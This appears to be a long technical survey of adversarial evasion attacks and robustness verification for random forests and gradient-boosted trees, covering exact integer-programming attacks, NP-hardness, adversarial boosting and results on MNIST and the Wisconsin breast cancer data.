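# Adversarial robustness of random forests and gradient-boosted trees on tabular data

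## Tree ensembles, small changes and the three benchmark datasets

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are the usual models for tabular data, where each row, or record, describes one patient, loan applicant or network connection by a fixed set of features. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep predicting correctly when someone makes small, deliberate changes to a record. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images, even though tree ensembles are common in lending, medicine and security, where people often have a motive to influence the outcome.

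Boosted trees have dominated prediction on tabular data for years, and *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular models, calls them the de facto standard in research and production. Neural networks pretrained for tables, such as TabPFN, now compete with them on small and medium-sized tables, but according to *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), boosted trees remain a strong and widely used baseline. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment through when the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

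### How trees and ensembles predict

A decision tree classifies a record by a chain of comparisons. Each internal node holds one feature and one threshold. A record goes left if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold, and right otherwise. The leaf at the end of the path holds the output. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this convention, but some software sends values equal to the threshold to the right.

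The training algorithm builds a tree by finding the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, splitting the training records there, and repeating the search in each part. It does not revise earlier splits. A single deep tree tends to fit noise in its training data, which is why ensembles combine many trees.

A random forest grows its trees independently. Each tree gets a random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, and at every split the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels some of those mistakes.

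Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. It fits each new tree f to the errors of the existing ensemble F, which stays fixed, and the ensemble then becomes F + f. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses labels y of +1 or −1 and weights each training record by exp(−y·F(x)) when fitting the next tree. A positive record that already scores 2 has a weight of about 0.14, while a misclassified positive record that scores −1 has a weight of about 2.7, roughly twenty times as much.

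After training, the difference between random forests and gradient-boosted trees hardly matters to an attacker. Both add up the outputs of K trees to get a score F(x) = f₁(x) + … + f_K(x), and in a two-class task the sign of the score gives the class. A forest also divides the sum by K, which does not change the sign.

### Boxes and jumps

The comparisons on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval. Suppose a path through a credit model requires a loan term of more than 12 and at most 24 months and a loan amount above 4,000 marks. Every record that meets those conditions reaches the same leaf, whatever its other values, so the leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible records. In an ensemble, a record falls into one leaf per tree, and the overlap of those K boxes is also a box. Every tree's output is constant within that overlap, so the total score is too. The score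 can change only in jumps, when a feature crosses a threshold.

The standard attacks on neural networks do not work well on this shape. They compute the gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each feature, and move the record in the direction that raises the error fastest. For a tree ensemble, the slope is zero everywhere inside a box and undefined at a threshold. Estimating it by experiment helps little, because a tiny change to a feature leaves the score unchanged unless the record lies right next to a threshold.

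However, the lack of a gradient does not affect how close inputs are to the thresholds. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, reports that the usual gradient methods do not work on random forests or XGBoost, a popular boosting package, but that XGBoost's flat leaves make it highly susceptible to random search guided by the model's scores.

An attacker who knows the trees can do better than random search. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) treats the task as a choice among boxes. The point in a given box closest to the original record is easy to find, because each feature keeps its value if it already lies in the box's interval and otherwise moves to the nearer edge. The hard part is finding the closest box whose score has the opposite sign, because there are so many candidates. An ensemble of 100 trees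 with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰. Many of these are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap, but far too many remain to check one by one.

### How to measure a small change

The tolerance, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. Experimenters usually first scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that one tolerance applies to all of them. If ages in a table run from 20 to 70, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the attacker shift an age by up to five years in either direction and, at the same time, every other feature by up to a tenth of its range.

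That reading of the tolerance assumes the ℓ∞ distance, one of four ways to measure how far a changed record x′ lies from the original x:

- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, √Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².
- ℓ0 is the number of features that differ.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) point out in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that minimising the ℓ0 norm favours changes of any size to very few features, while minimising the ℓ∞ norm spreads small changes over many. A forger who can completely alter one document resembles the ℓ0 attacker, while slight measurement error in every column is closer to ℓ∞.

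The smallest flipping change is the shortest distance a record x must move to change the model's prediction, or the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ for which the model assigns x and x + δ to different classes. For a whole test set, researchers report the attack success rate and robust error. The attack success rate is the share of attacked records whose prediction the attack flips within the tolerance. Attacks normally start only from records that the model classified correctly. Robust error is the share of all test records that the model already misclassifies or can be made to misclassify within the tolerance.

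The attack success rate and the robust error can differ considerably. If a model misclassifies 5% of its test records and an attack flips 40% of the rest, the attack success rate is 40%, but the robust error is at least 43% (5% plus 40% of 95%). Dyrmishi and colleagues add that robust accuracy, the share of attacked records still classified correctly, equals one minus the attack success rate only when every attacked record was classified correctly before the attack. Studies that also attack misclassified records mix the model's ordinary mistakes into the attack success rate.

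### Three trees worked through

For example, an ensemble could consist of three trees. Tree A gives +1 if the feature x1 is at least 0.50, and −1 otherwise. Tree B gives +1 if x2 is at least 0.40, and −1 otherwise. Tree C gives +0.5 if x3 is at least 0.10, and −0.5 otherwise. The record (0.52, 0.45, 0.90) passes all three thresholds and scores 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the prediction is positive.

There are only eight boxes, so a complete search is possible. Each change in the last column must be slightly larger than the figure shown, because a value exactly on a threshold still meets the "at least" condition.

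| Features moved below their thresholds | Score | Prediction | ℓ∞ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | positive | 0 |
| x1 | 0.5 | positive | 0.02 |
| x2 | 0.5 | positive | 0.05 |
| x3 | 1.5 | positive | 0.80 |
| x1 and x2 | −1.5 | negative | 0.05 |
| x1 and x3 | −0.5 | negative | 0.80 |
| x2 and x3 | −0.5 | negative | 0.80 |
| All three | −2.5 | negative | 0.80 |

Changing any one feature alone does not flip the prediction, but changing x1 and x2 together does. The ℓ∞ distance is the larger of the two changes, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that flips the prediction is just over 0.05. The same pair of changes has an ℓ1 distance of just over 0.07, an ℓ2 distance of just over 0.054 and an ℓ0 distance of 2, the number of features changed.

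At a tolerance of 0.04, the attacker can lower x1 to 0.48 and switch tree A, but can lower x2 only to 0.41, so tree B stays at +1. The lowest score within reach is 0.5, and the prediction holds. At a tolerance of 0.06, the attacker can reach the record (0.49, 0.39, 0.90), which scores −1.5. The prediction flips at a tolerance of 0.05, although the record is only 0.02 from its nearest threshold. Records in a test set flip at different tolerances, so the number of flipped predictions rises with the tolerance.

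### Failed attacks, exact attacks and proofs

Suppose an attacker with a tolerance of 0.06 changes one feature of this record at a time, and the prediction stays positive on every attempt. These failures don't prove that the model is robust within that tolerance, because the search may have missed a change that flips the prediction. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the smallest such change, because it produces an example that anyone can check.

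Attacks on real ensembles can greatly overestimate the smallest change needed to alter a prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on a boosted-tree model with 200 trees per class, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. SignOPT and HopSkipJump, which use only the predicted label, found ℓ∞ changes 13.93 and 8.36 times as large as the true minimum. Zhang and colleagues' own attack found changes 2.07 times as large. It starts from a record that the model assigns to a different class and moves it closer to the original by changing which leaf it reaches in one tree at a time, which can shift several features together. If a tester used either label-only attack and allowed changes up to twice the true minimum, the attack would fail on a typical record.

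An exact attack removes the doubt because it provably finds the smallest change that flips the prediction, or proves that none exists within the tolerance. The table above shows an exact attack by brute force. Kantchelian and colleagues use an integer programme to do the same for real ensembles. They also proved the problem NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. On that MNIST model, the exact search took 375 seconds per record, against 0.237 seconds for the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The problem is much easier for a single tree. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the record to the box of every leaf with a different class and take the smallest, which needs time proportional to the size of the tree.

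Verification methods are a compromise. They prove a lower bound, a distance within which no flip exists, without necessarily finding the exact minimum. Andriushchenko and Hein describe a simple method that adds up the worst output each tree could give within the tolerance. For the three trees at a tolerance of 0.04, the worst outputs are −1, +1 and +0.5. Their sum is 0.5, which is positive, so the record is provably safe at that tolerance. In larger ensembles, many trees share features, and one tree's worst leaf may require a value below 0.3 while another's requires the same feature to be above 0.4. No record can satisfy both, so the sum can be worse than any output an attacker could achieve, which makes the bound too pessimistic, though still valid.

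An attack gives a lower bound on a model's robust error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. Suppose a model misclassifies 4 of 100 test records, an attack causes it to misclassify another 30, and a verifier proves that no allowed change can cause an error on 55 of the rest. The remaining 11 records are undecided, so the robust error is between 34% and 45%. Published figures based on an attack alone may therefore understate the robust error.

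How much an attacker can find also depends on access. White-box attackers know the model's thresholds and leaf values, which the exact methods require. Black-box attackers can only send records to the model and read the scores or labels it returns. In the three-tree case, lowering x1 to 0.49 cuts the score from 2.5 to 0.5. That is a strong hint to continue, but an attacker who sees only labels would miss it because the label is "positive" both times. Some attackers build a substitute model, find changes that flip its predictions, and try them on the real model. The smallest change that flips the real model's prediction depends only on the model and the record, not on the attacker's access.

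### Adult income, German credit and breast cancer

Much of the evidence on tree ensembles comes from a few old public datasets in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository. The largest of the most relevant ones is *Adult* (1996), with 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 census database. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Of the 14 features, six are numerical, such as age, capital gain and weekly working hours, and eight are categorical, such as occupation, marital status and native country.

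German credit is much smaller. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) has 1,000 loan applicants, 7 numerical and 13 qualitative features, and a label for good or bad credit risk. It includes a cost matrix that makes accepting a bad risk five times as costly as refusing a good one, and a second version with only numerical features. The repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, reports severe coding errors in the widely used version. It dates the loans to 1973–1975 and counts 700 good and 300 bad ones, with the bad deliberately overrepresented. It also treats only duration, amount and age as quantitative. The amounts were transformed in an unknown way, so nobody can convert a change of 0.05 in the scaled amount back into marks.

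Two different datasets are called Wisconsin breast cancer, and the task in both is to classify cases as benign or malignant. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) contains 699 cases that the physician William Wolberg reported in batches between 1989 and 1991. Each case has nine features, including clump thickness and uniformity of cell size, graded in whole numbers from 1 to 10. Georgia Tech lists 458 of the cases as benign and 241 as malignant. The repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) has 569 records, each with 30 continuous measurements that software computed from digitized images of cell nuclei. The measurements describe ten properties, including radius, texture and area.

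A third variant, mldata's *breast-cancer* (2010), appears often in robustness papers. It reproduces the original data as copied by LIBSVM, a machine-learning software package. It has 683 records, because its makers dropped 16 with missing values, and ten features instead of the original nine. The extra feature is the sample's identification number, so a tree trained on this file can split on a number with no medical meaning, and an attacker can exploit that split. LIBSVM also scales most of its datasets to between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. A tolerance of 0.1 covers a tenth of the first range but only a twentieth of the second.

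A uniform tolerance makes the most sense for the diagnostic data. A second image of the same tissue would give slightly different radii and areas, and a model whose diagnosis changes because of that difference is unreliable whether or not anyone attacks it. The tolerance is still imperfect because some features depend on others. Compactness, for instance, is calculated from perimeter and area, so an attack that changes only one of the three can produce measurements that no real nuclei would have.

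The original data fit less well because their grades are whole numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grade is a ninth of the range, about 0.11. If a tree has a threshold at 2.5, a change of about 0.056 is enough to move a record from grade 3 to just below the threshold, a value no pathologist could have entered. An attack restricted to whole-number grades would need a change of about 0.11.

Categorical features have no small steps. Software commonly turns a category with m values into m columns of zeros and ones, as in Kohavi and Becker's *a4a*, a recoded version of Adult. Changing someone from "married" to "divorced" moves two columns across their whole range. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the smallest ℓ∞ change on yes/no features is always 1, and that tree-building software generally places the threshold at 0.5. An attacker who may use fractions therefore cannot affect any category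 with a tolerance of 0.3, but with 0.6 can push any or all of these columns across their thresholds at once, and so can make the model treat the person as married, divorced and widowed together.

Counting changed features with ℓ0 avoids the fractions, but a small ℓ0 change can still alter the correct decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed". This alters only one feature, the smallest possible ℓ0 change, but it makes the applicant a greater risk, so a model that switches from approval to refusal is probably right.

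## The smallest change that flips a prediction: the 2016 digit study

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues published an exact attack on tree ensembles, which they tested on images of handwritten digits. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on verifying tree-based classifiers, describes their study as the first seminal work on certifying the security of tree ensembles. The attack uses only the trees' thresholds and outputs, so it works on tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications, as well as on images. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) used it to represent the strongest attacker with full access to the model, and in 2026 other researchers ran it on network traffic.

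### The integer programme

A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. In a mixed-integer linear programme, some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1, while the rest can be fractions. Commercial solvers handle such programmes well, so the task is to translate the trees into constraints. Every solution must correspond to a possible record with a different prediction, and the weighted sum must equal that record's distance from the original.

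Kantchelian and colleagues explain the translation with a single tree, two features, x0 and x1, and a record with x0 = 0 and x1 = 3. The root of the tree compares x0 with 2. If x0 is below 2, the next node compares x0 with 1. Otherwise, it compares x1 with 1. The tree has three comparisons and four leaves.

Each comparison gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false:

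- p0 = 1 if x0 < 2
- p1 = 1 if x0 < 1
- p2 = 1 if x1 < 1

For the original record, these are 1, 1 and 0. The table gives the values for the nearest record in each leaf's box, with its distance from the original. The distances for leaf 3 are very slightly too small, because x1 must be less than 1, not equal to it.

| Leaf | Records in its box | Output | p0, p1, p2 | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 squared | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
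| 1 | x0 < 1 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x0 < 2 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x0 ≥ 2 and x1 < 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | x0 ≥ 2 and x1 ≥ 1 | +2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Some combinations of predicate values are impossible. A number below 1 is also below 2, so the constraint p1 ≤ p0 rules out p1 = 1 when p0 = 0. In an ensemble, the programme sorts all the thresholds on a feature, whichever trees they come from, and requires the variables to follow the same order. The simple bound that adds up each tree's worst output leaves out these constraints across trees, so it can be too pessimistic.

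The programme also needs to know which leaf the record reaches. Each leaf gets a variable, here q1 to q4, and the constraint q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 = 1 makes exactly one leaf active. Further constraints connect the leaves to the comparisons above them. At the root, the rule is q1 + q2 = p0 = 1 − (q3 + q4), so one of the first two leaves is active exactly when x0 is below 2. The lower comparisons have weaker rules:

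- q1 ≤ p1 ≤ 1 − q2
- q3 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − q4

If leaf 1 is active, p1 has to be 1, and if leaf 2 is active, p1 has to be 0. If the record goes the other way at the root, q1 and q2 are both 0, and this pair of inequalities leaves p1 free. The constraints have to be inequalities rather than equations because a record does not pass through every comparison in the tree.

The leaf variables can take fractional values, but the constraints force them to be 0 or 1 once the predicate variables are whole numbers. A solver first solves an easier problem in which the yes/no variables can take fractions. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, tries it as 0 and as 1, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. Because the solver doesn't need to branch on the leaf variables, it finishes sooner.

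The mislabelling constraint forces the prediction to change. The original record has a score of −2, so the new score must be at least zero: −2q1 + q2 − q3 + 2q4 ≥ 0. Only leaves 2 and 4 satisfy this. For an ensemble, the sum covers the leaves of every tree, with each leaf's variable multiplied by that leaf's output.

The last part is the objective, the distance to minimise. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and the predicate variables determine which interval the new value lies in. The cheapest value in an interval is always the original value or the nearer edge, so the cost of each interval is a fixed number that can go into the programme in advance. For this record, the objectives are:

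- ℓ0: 1 − p1 + p2
- ℓ1: 2 − p0 − p1 + 2p2
- ℓ2 squared: 4 − 3p0 − p1 + 4p2
- ℓ∞: a new variable b, with the constraints 2 − p0 − p1 ≤ b and 2p2 ≤ b

Squaring the ℓ2 distance does not change which record is nearest, and it lets the contributions of the features be added together. This improved on a 2015 draft of the study, in which the ℓ2 distance made the programme quadratic and the solver reached its one-hour limit every time.

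Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the smallest change that flips the prediction is to raise x0 from 0 to 1, which reaches leaf 2 at a distance of 1. Under ℓ0, leaves 2 and 4 tie because each requires changing one feature, and the size of the change doesn't count.

Further constraints can express rules about which records are possible, which matter more for tables than for images. Suppose a category such as marital status occupies K columns of zeros and ones, and pᵢ is 1 when column i is below 0.5. The equation p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1 then requires exactly one column to be 1, so a person cannot be both married and divorced. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* points out that the method can minimise any linear objective, so features that are harder to alter can be given a larger weight.

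### Why evasion is hard in the worst case

A problem is NP-complete if proposed answers are quick to check and a fast method for finding them would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast method. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that evasion is NP-complete even if the attacker accepts a change of any size and only needs to find some record with a positive score.

Checking an answer takes only one pass through the trees. The proof shows that finding one is hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x0 or not x1 or x2", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

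In the translation, each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a small tree that checks its three variables one after another. Only one combination of values makes a clause false. For "x0 or not x1 or x2", that combination is x0 false, x1 true and x2 false. The leaf for that combination outputs minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf outputs +1.

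If the formula has 13 clauses, a choice of values that satisfies them all scores 13. If one clause fails, its tree contributes −13 and the other 12 trees contribute at most 12 in total, so the score is −1 or lower. A record with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding such records in every ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

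Checking robustness remains hard for distances such as ℓ1 and ℓ2 even when each tree has only one split, according to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). That paper instead restricts how the trees in an ensemble relate to one another, and identifies a class of ensembles whose robustness a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

Finding the smallest change is usually easier for trained models than in the worst case. In the proof's ensemble, any single tree can keep the total score negative, so a record that satisfies 12 of 13 clauses still has a negative score. Boosted trees tend to make many small contributions, and many different combinations of leaves can flip the prediction. The programme's size also grows only in proportion to the model's. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has at most 15,000 comparisons and 16,000 leaves. In the 2015 draft, solving times ranged from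 a few seconds to 30 minutes.

The solver can still fail on difficult models, as it did on the hardened trees in the same study. When an approximate answer is enough, the search by Zhang and colleagues is a much faster alternative.

### Twos, sixes and seven models

Kantchelian and colleagues used the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 features, one per pixel, with values from 0 to 1. They chose MNIST because it is well studied, they considered its labels free of errors, and its pixels can vary independently. Pictures also make it easy to see how small a change is. For the attacks, they picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison.

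The linear models were two logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the pixels. One was trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to concentrate the weight on a few pixels, and the other with an ℓ2 penalty, which spreads it out. The kernel machine scores an image by its similarity to stored training images. The convex polytope machine takes the highest score from thirty linear classifiers for each digit and compares the two digits' scores, which makes it equivalent to a shallow neural network.

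| Model | Size or type | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ1 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ2 penalty | logistic regression | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | three hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | best effort |
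| Kernel machine | support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

An error rate of 0.20% means about four of the 1,990 images were misclassified, and 0.25% means about five, so the five nonlinear models were practically tied on accuracy. Their error rates are probably slightly too low, because Kantchelian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest error on the test images.

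Despite their accuracy, the boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to evade on all four distances. Negligible ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes flipped their predictions. In the 2015 draft, which used slightly different settings and had no random forest, flipping the boosted trees' prediction took a median of eight changed pixels, about 1% of the image. The kernel machine appeared to be the hardest model to evade. The neural network and the convex polytope machine were about equally hard to evade.

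However, the attacks on the neural network and the kernel machine were approximate. Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and for ℓ0 they changed one pixel at a time and tried a grid of values. Both models may therefore be less robust than they appeared, and a better attack could narrow or even reverse their lead over the trees.

The comparison with the other models is firmer, because the solver found the true minimum change for both the trees and those models. The trees were easier to evade than linear models with about six times the trees' error rate, so high accuracy on ordinary images did not guarantee robustness. The trees were also easier to evade than the convex polytope machine, which was as accurate as the random forest.

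All of this comes from one pair of digits, and the peer reviewers of Kantchelian and colleagues objected to that. One reviewer suspected that the real cause was feature selection, arguing that boosted trees typically use only a few pixels of an image, so changing one important pixel can move the score a lot. The reviewer asked what would happen on a table with few features of similar weight, such as the German credit data.

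Some evidence supports this explanation. The linear model with the ℓ1 penalty was considerably easier to evade than the one with the ℓ2 penalty, which Kantchelian and colleagues also attributed to large weights on a few pixels. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that successful attacks on tree ensembles tend to change the same small set of features. But a random forest considers a random subset of pixels at every split, which should make it rely on more of them, and it still ranked near the bottom. Feature selection is probably part of the cause, but the digit study did not vary it separately.

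### Is linearity to blame?

When the study appeared, a popular explanation for adversarial examples was that neural networks behave too much like linear models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear score with n weights of average size m. If an attacker shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction helps the attack, the score changes by ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of features, even when each shift is tiny.

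For example, with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the score can change by 3.92. With ten features and the same average weight and tolerance, it can change by only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on images by attacking a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at a tolerance of 0.25. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because designers make them nearly linear to ease training. They also argued that more nonlinear models, such as ones with Gaussian kernels, can resist these attacks better.

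Tree ensembles are a problem for this account. Their scores change only in jumps, so they are far from locally linear, yet small input changes flip their predictions. Kantchelian and colleagues noted in their draft that boosted trees were even easier to evade than the neural network, despite their extreme nonlinearity. That comparison is uncertain, for the reason given above, but the argument does not depend on it. The existence of adversarial examples for a very nonlinear model is enough to show that local linearity is not their only cause and that nonlinearity alone does not protect a model.

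Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples and that it is the main cause in neural networks. Both claims could be true even if trees fail for another reason.

A defender of the linear account could also reply that in a large ensemble, a thousand trees with slightly different thresholds produce many small steps that together resemble a slope. An attacker who changes many features a little could then add up many small effects, as in a linear model. This may well explain some of the ℓ∞ results. It fits the ℓ0 results less well, because an attacker who needs to change only eight pixels is not relying on hundreds of tiny changes. Tables are a useful test because they often have between ten and thirty features, which leaves much less room for small effects to accumulate.

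Experiments on neural networks also provide direct evidence against the linear account. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. If such a network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They computed every piece on the straight line between the two and found that the line crossed many of them, usually more than a line in a random direction did. They then tested the weaker assumption that the pieces have similar slopes, and found that the slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks with robust training were more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity makes a network fragile.

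Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that neural networks are vulnerable because they store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. Tree ensembles have no such internal representation, so this could not explain the digit results.

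A geometric explanation by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, might apply more easily to tree ensembles, although they tested it only on neural networks. They found that the images one ordinary network confidently assigns to a class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so almost any image is close to some of them. The boxes of a tree ensemble also extend in every dimension, because the path to a leaf restricts only the features it tests, and each of those only to an interval.

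### Symbolic prediction

Training against attacks requires millions of adversarial examples, and the integer programme is too slow to produce that many. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore built a fast approximate attack for the ℓ0 distance. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the opposite class, and it stops when the prediction flips.

Finding the best single change takes the most computation. The score can change at any threshold, so a simple search over 1,000 trees of depth 4 may have to try up to 15,000 values and run each through all 1,000 trees, which makes 15 million tree evaluations for one step. Symbolic prediction avoids this by going through each tree once and tracking the set of records that could reach each node while differing from the original in at most one feature. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing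 two features or giving one feature contradictory values.

In the one-tree example, the original record has x0 = 0 and x1 = 3 and reaches leaf 1, with an output of −2. The procedure finds two other leaves within reach:

- Leaf 2, if x0 is at least 1 and below 2, which raises the score by 3
- Leaf 4, if x0 is at least 2, which raises the score by 4

The attack drops leaf 3, because a record can reach it only if both features change, and then picks leaf 4. This is sensible for ℓ0, which does not measure the size of a change, but leaf 2 is nearer on the other three distances.

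For an ensemble, the procedure collects such a list from every tree, lines up the intervals for each feature, and picks the interval with the largest total gain. This takes time proportional to |f| log |f|, where |f| is the size of the model.

The attack can miss changes that only work in combination. If leaf 3 had an output of +1 and the other leaves −2, no single change would improve the score, so the attack would have no basis for choosing one. The integer programme would still find leaf 3.

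### Adversarial boosting

Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, so there is an opportunity to attack the unfinished ensemble before each new tree. Adversarial boosting uses it as follows:

1. For each of the 11,876 training images, symbolic prediction changes up to 28 pixels to make the current ensemble's score as wrong as possible.
2. The altered images join the originals with their correct labels, which doubles the training set.
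3. The boosting algorithm fits the next tree to the combined set, and the process starts again with new altered images.

The 28-pixel limit is the length of the image's diagonal. Kantchelian and colleagues judged that changing so few of the 784 pixels cannot make a 2 look like a 6, so the original label remains correct. It is much harder to guarantee that the label stays correct for tabular data, where changing a single feature can turn a good loan applicant into a bad one.

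Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at a time. The trees had to be deeper, with a depth of 6 instead of 4, to keep the error acceptable. The final error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary boosted trees, a difference of one test image.

The hardened trees were more robust to ℓ0 changes than any other model in the study, including the kernel machine. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley thesis that covers the same work, reports that they were five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles and two times less susceptible than the convex polytope machine. Those figures presumably refer to ℓ0, because the hardened trees were easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

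The evidence that hardening reduced robustness on three distances is stronger than the evidence that it increased robustness on ℓ0. The solver could not finish on the hardened trees even after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues started it from the fast attack's result and took the best solution after an hour. That solution may be larger than the true minimum, so the hardened trees may be less robust on ℓ0 than they seem. On the other three distances, the solver had already found smaller changes than the ordinary trees required, and a longer search could only have found even smaller ones.

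The 2015 draft provides better evidence that hardening can help against ℓ0 changes. Its simpler method retrained the whole model 60 times on a growing collection of altered images. The solver could still find exact ℓ0 answers for those models, although some took several hours. The first few rounds made the trees easier to evade, but by the end the median number of pixel changes needed to evade them had risen from 8 to 30. Robustness on the other three distances again got worse.

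This may be because hardening teaches the ensemble to rely a little on many pixels instead of heavily on a few, though the study did not test this. An attacker who can change only 28 pixels would then have less influence, but one who can slightly change all 784 would have more. A reviewer asked whether combining several distances in one objective would avoid the problem. The draft lists hardening boosted trees against all four types of attack at once as an open problem.

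## Breast cancer data: how flipped predictions grow with the tolerance

Tree ensembles trained on the original Wisconsin breast cancer data classify almost every ordinary test record correctly, but an attacker with a large enough tolerance can flip most of their predictions. The usual version of the data has only ten features, compared with 784 pixels in a digit image, so the flips cannot come from hundreds of tiny changes adding up. In the main measurements, from 2019 and 2020, researchers trained undefended models on 546 records, tested them on some or all of the other 137, and computed the key figures exactly. No later attack can improve on those figures, although a model trained differently could give different ones.

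### From one error to 111

Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees of depth 4 and kept 78, a number they chose using separate validation records. The model misclassified one of the 137 test records, a test error of 0.7%. At a tolerance of 0.3, an attacker could make it misclassify 111 of the 137, a robust error of 81.0%. Excluding the record it already misclassified, the attack success rate is 110 out of 136, or 80.9%. A rule that labelled every tumour benign would do better under attack, because it would misclassify only about a third of cases at any tolerance.

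Because the test set has only 137 records, the robust error on a much larger set of similar cases could be anywhere from about 74% to 88%, by the usual formula for sampling error.

Boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, did worse. They misclassified four test records (2.9%), and an attacker with the same tolerance could raise that to 135 (98.5%).

The exact figure for stumps can be computed without an integer programme because each stump splits on only one feature. The score is therefore a sum of separate functions, F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where g_k adds up all the stumps that split on feature k. Under the ℓ∞ distance, changing one feature does not restrict the others, so the lowest score within the tolerance is the sum of the lowest values of each g_k within the tolerance. Suppose the stumps on clump thickness contribute +0.6 at a record's own grade but −0.2 at another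 value within the tolerance. An attacker who wants a low score chooses the value that gives −0.2, regardless of the other features. Sorting the thresholds allows the calculation to run in time proportional to T log T for T stumps.

This shortcut fails for deeper trees because their leaves depend on several features at once. For these trees, Andriushchenko and Hein used the integer programme from the digit study, but only to check whether any change within the tolerance flips the prediction. This was on average about a hundred times faster than finding the smallest such change. The quick bound that adds up each tree's worst output was nearly as accurate on these data. It gave 112 vulnerable records for the depth-4 trees, one more than the exact count, and all 137 for the stumps, two more than the exact count.

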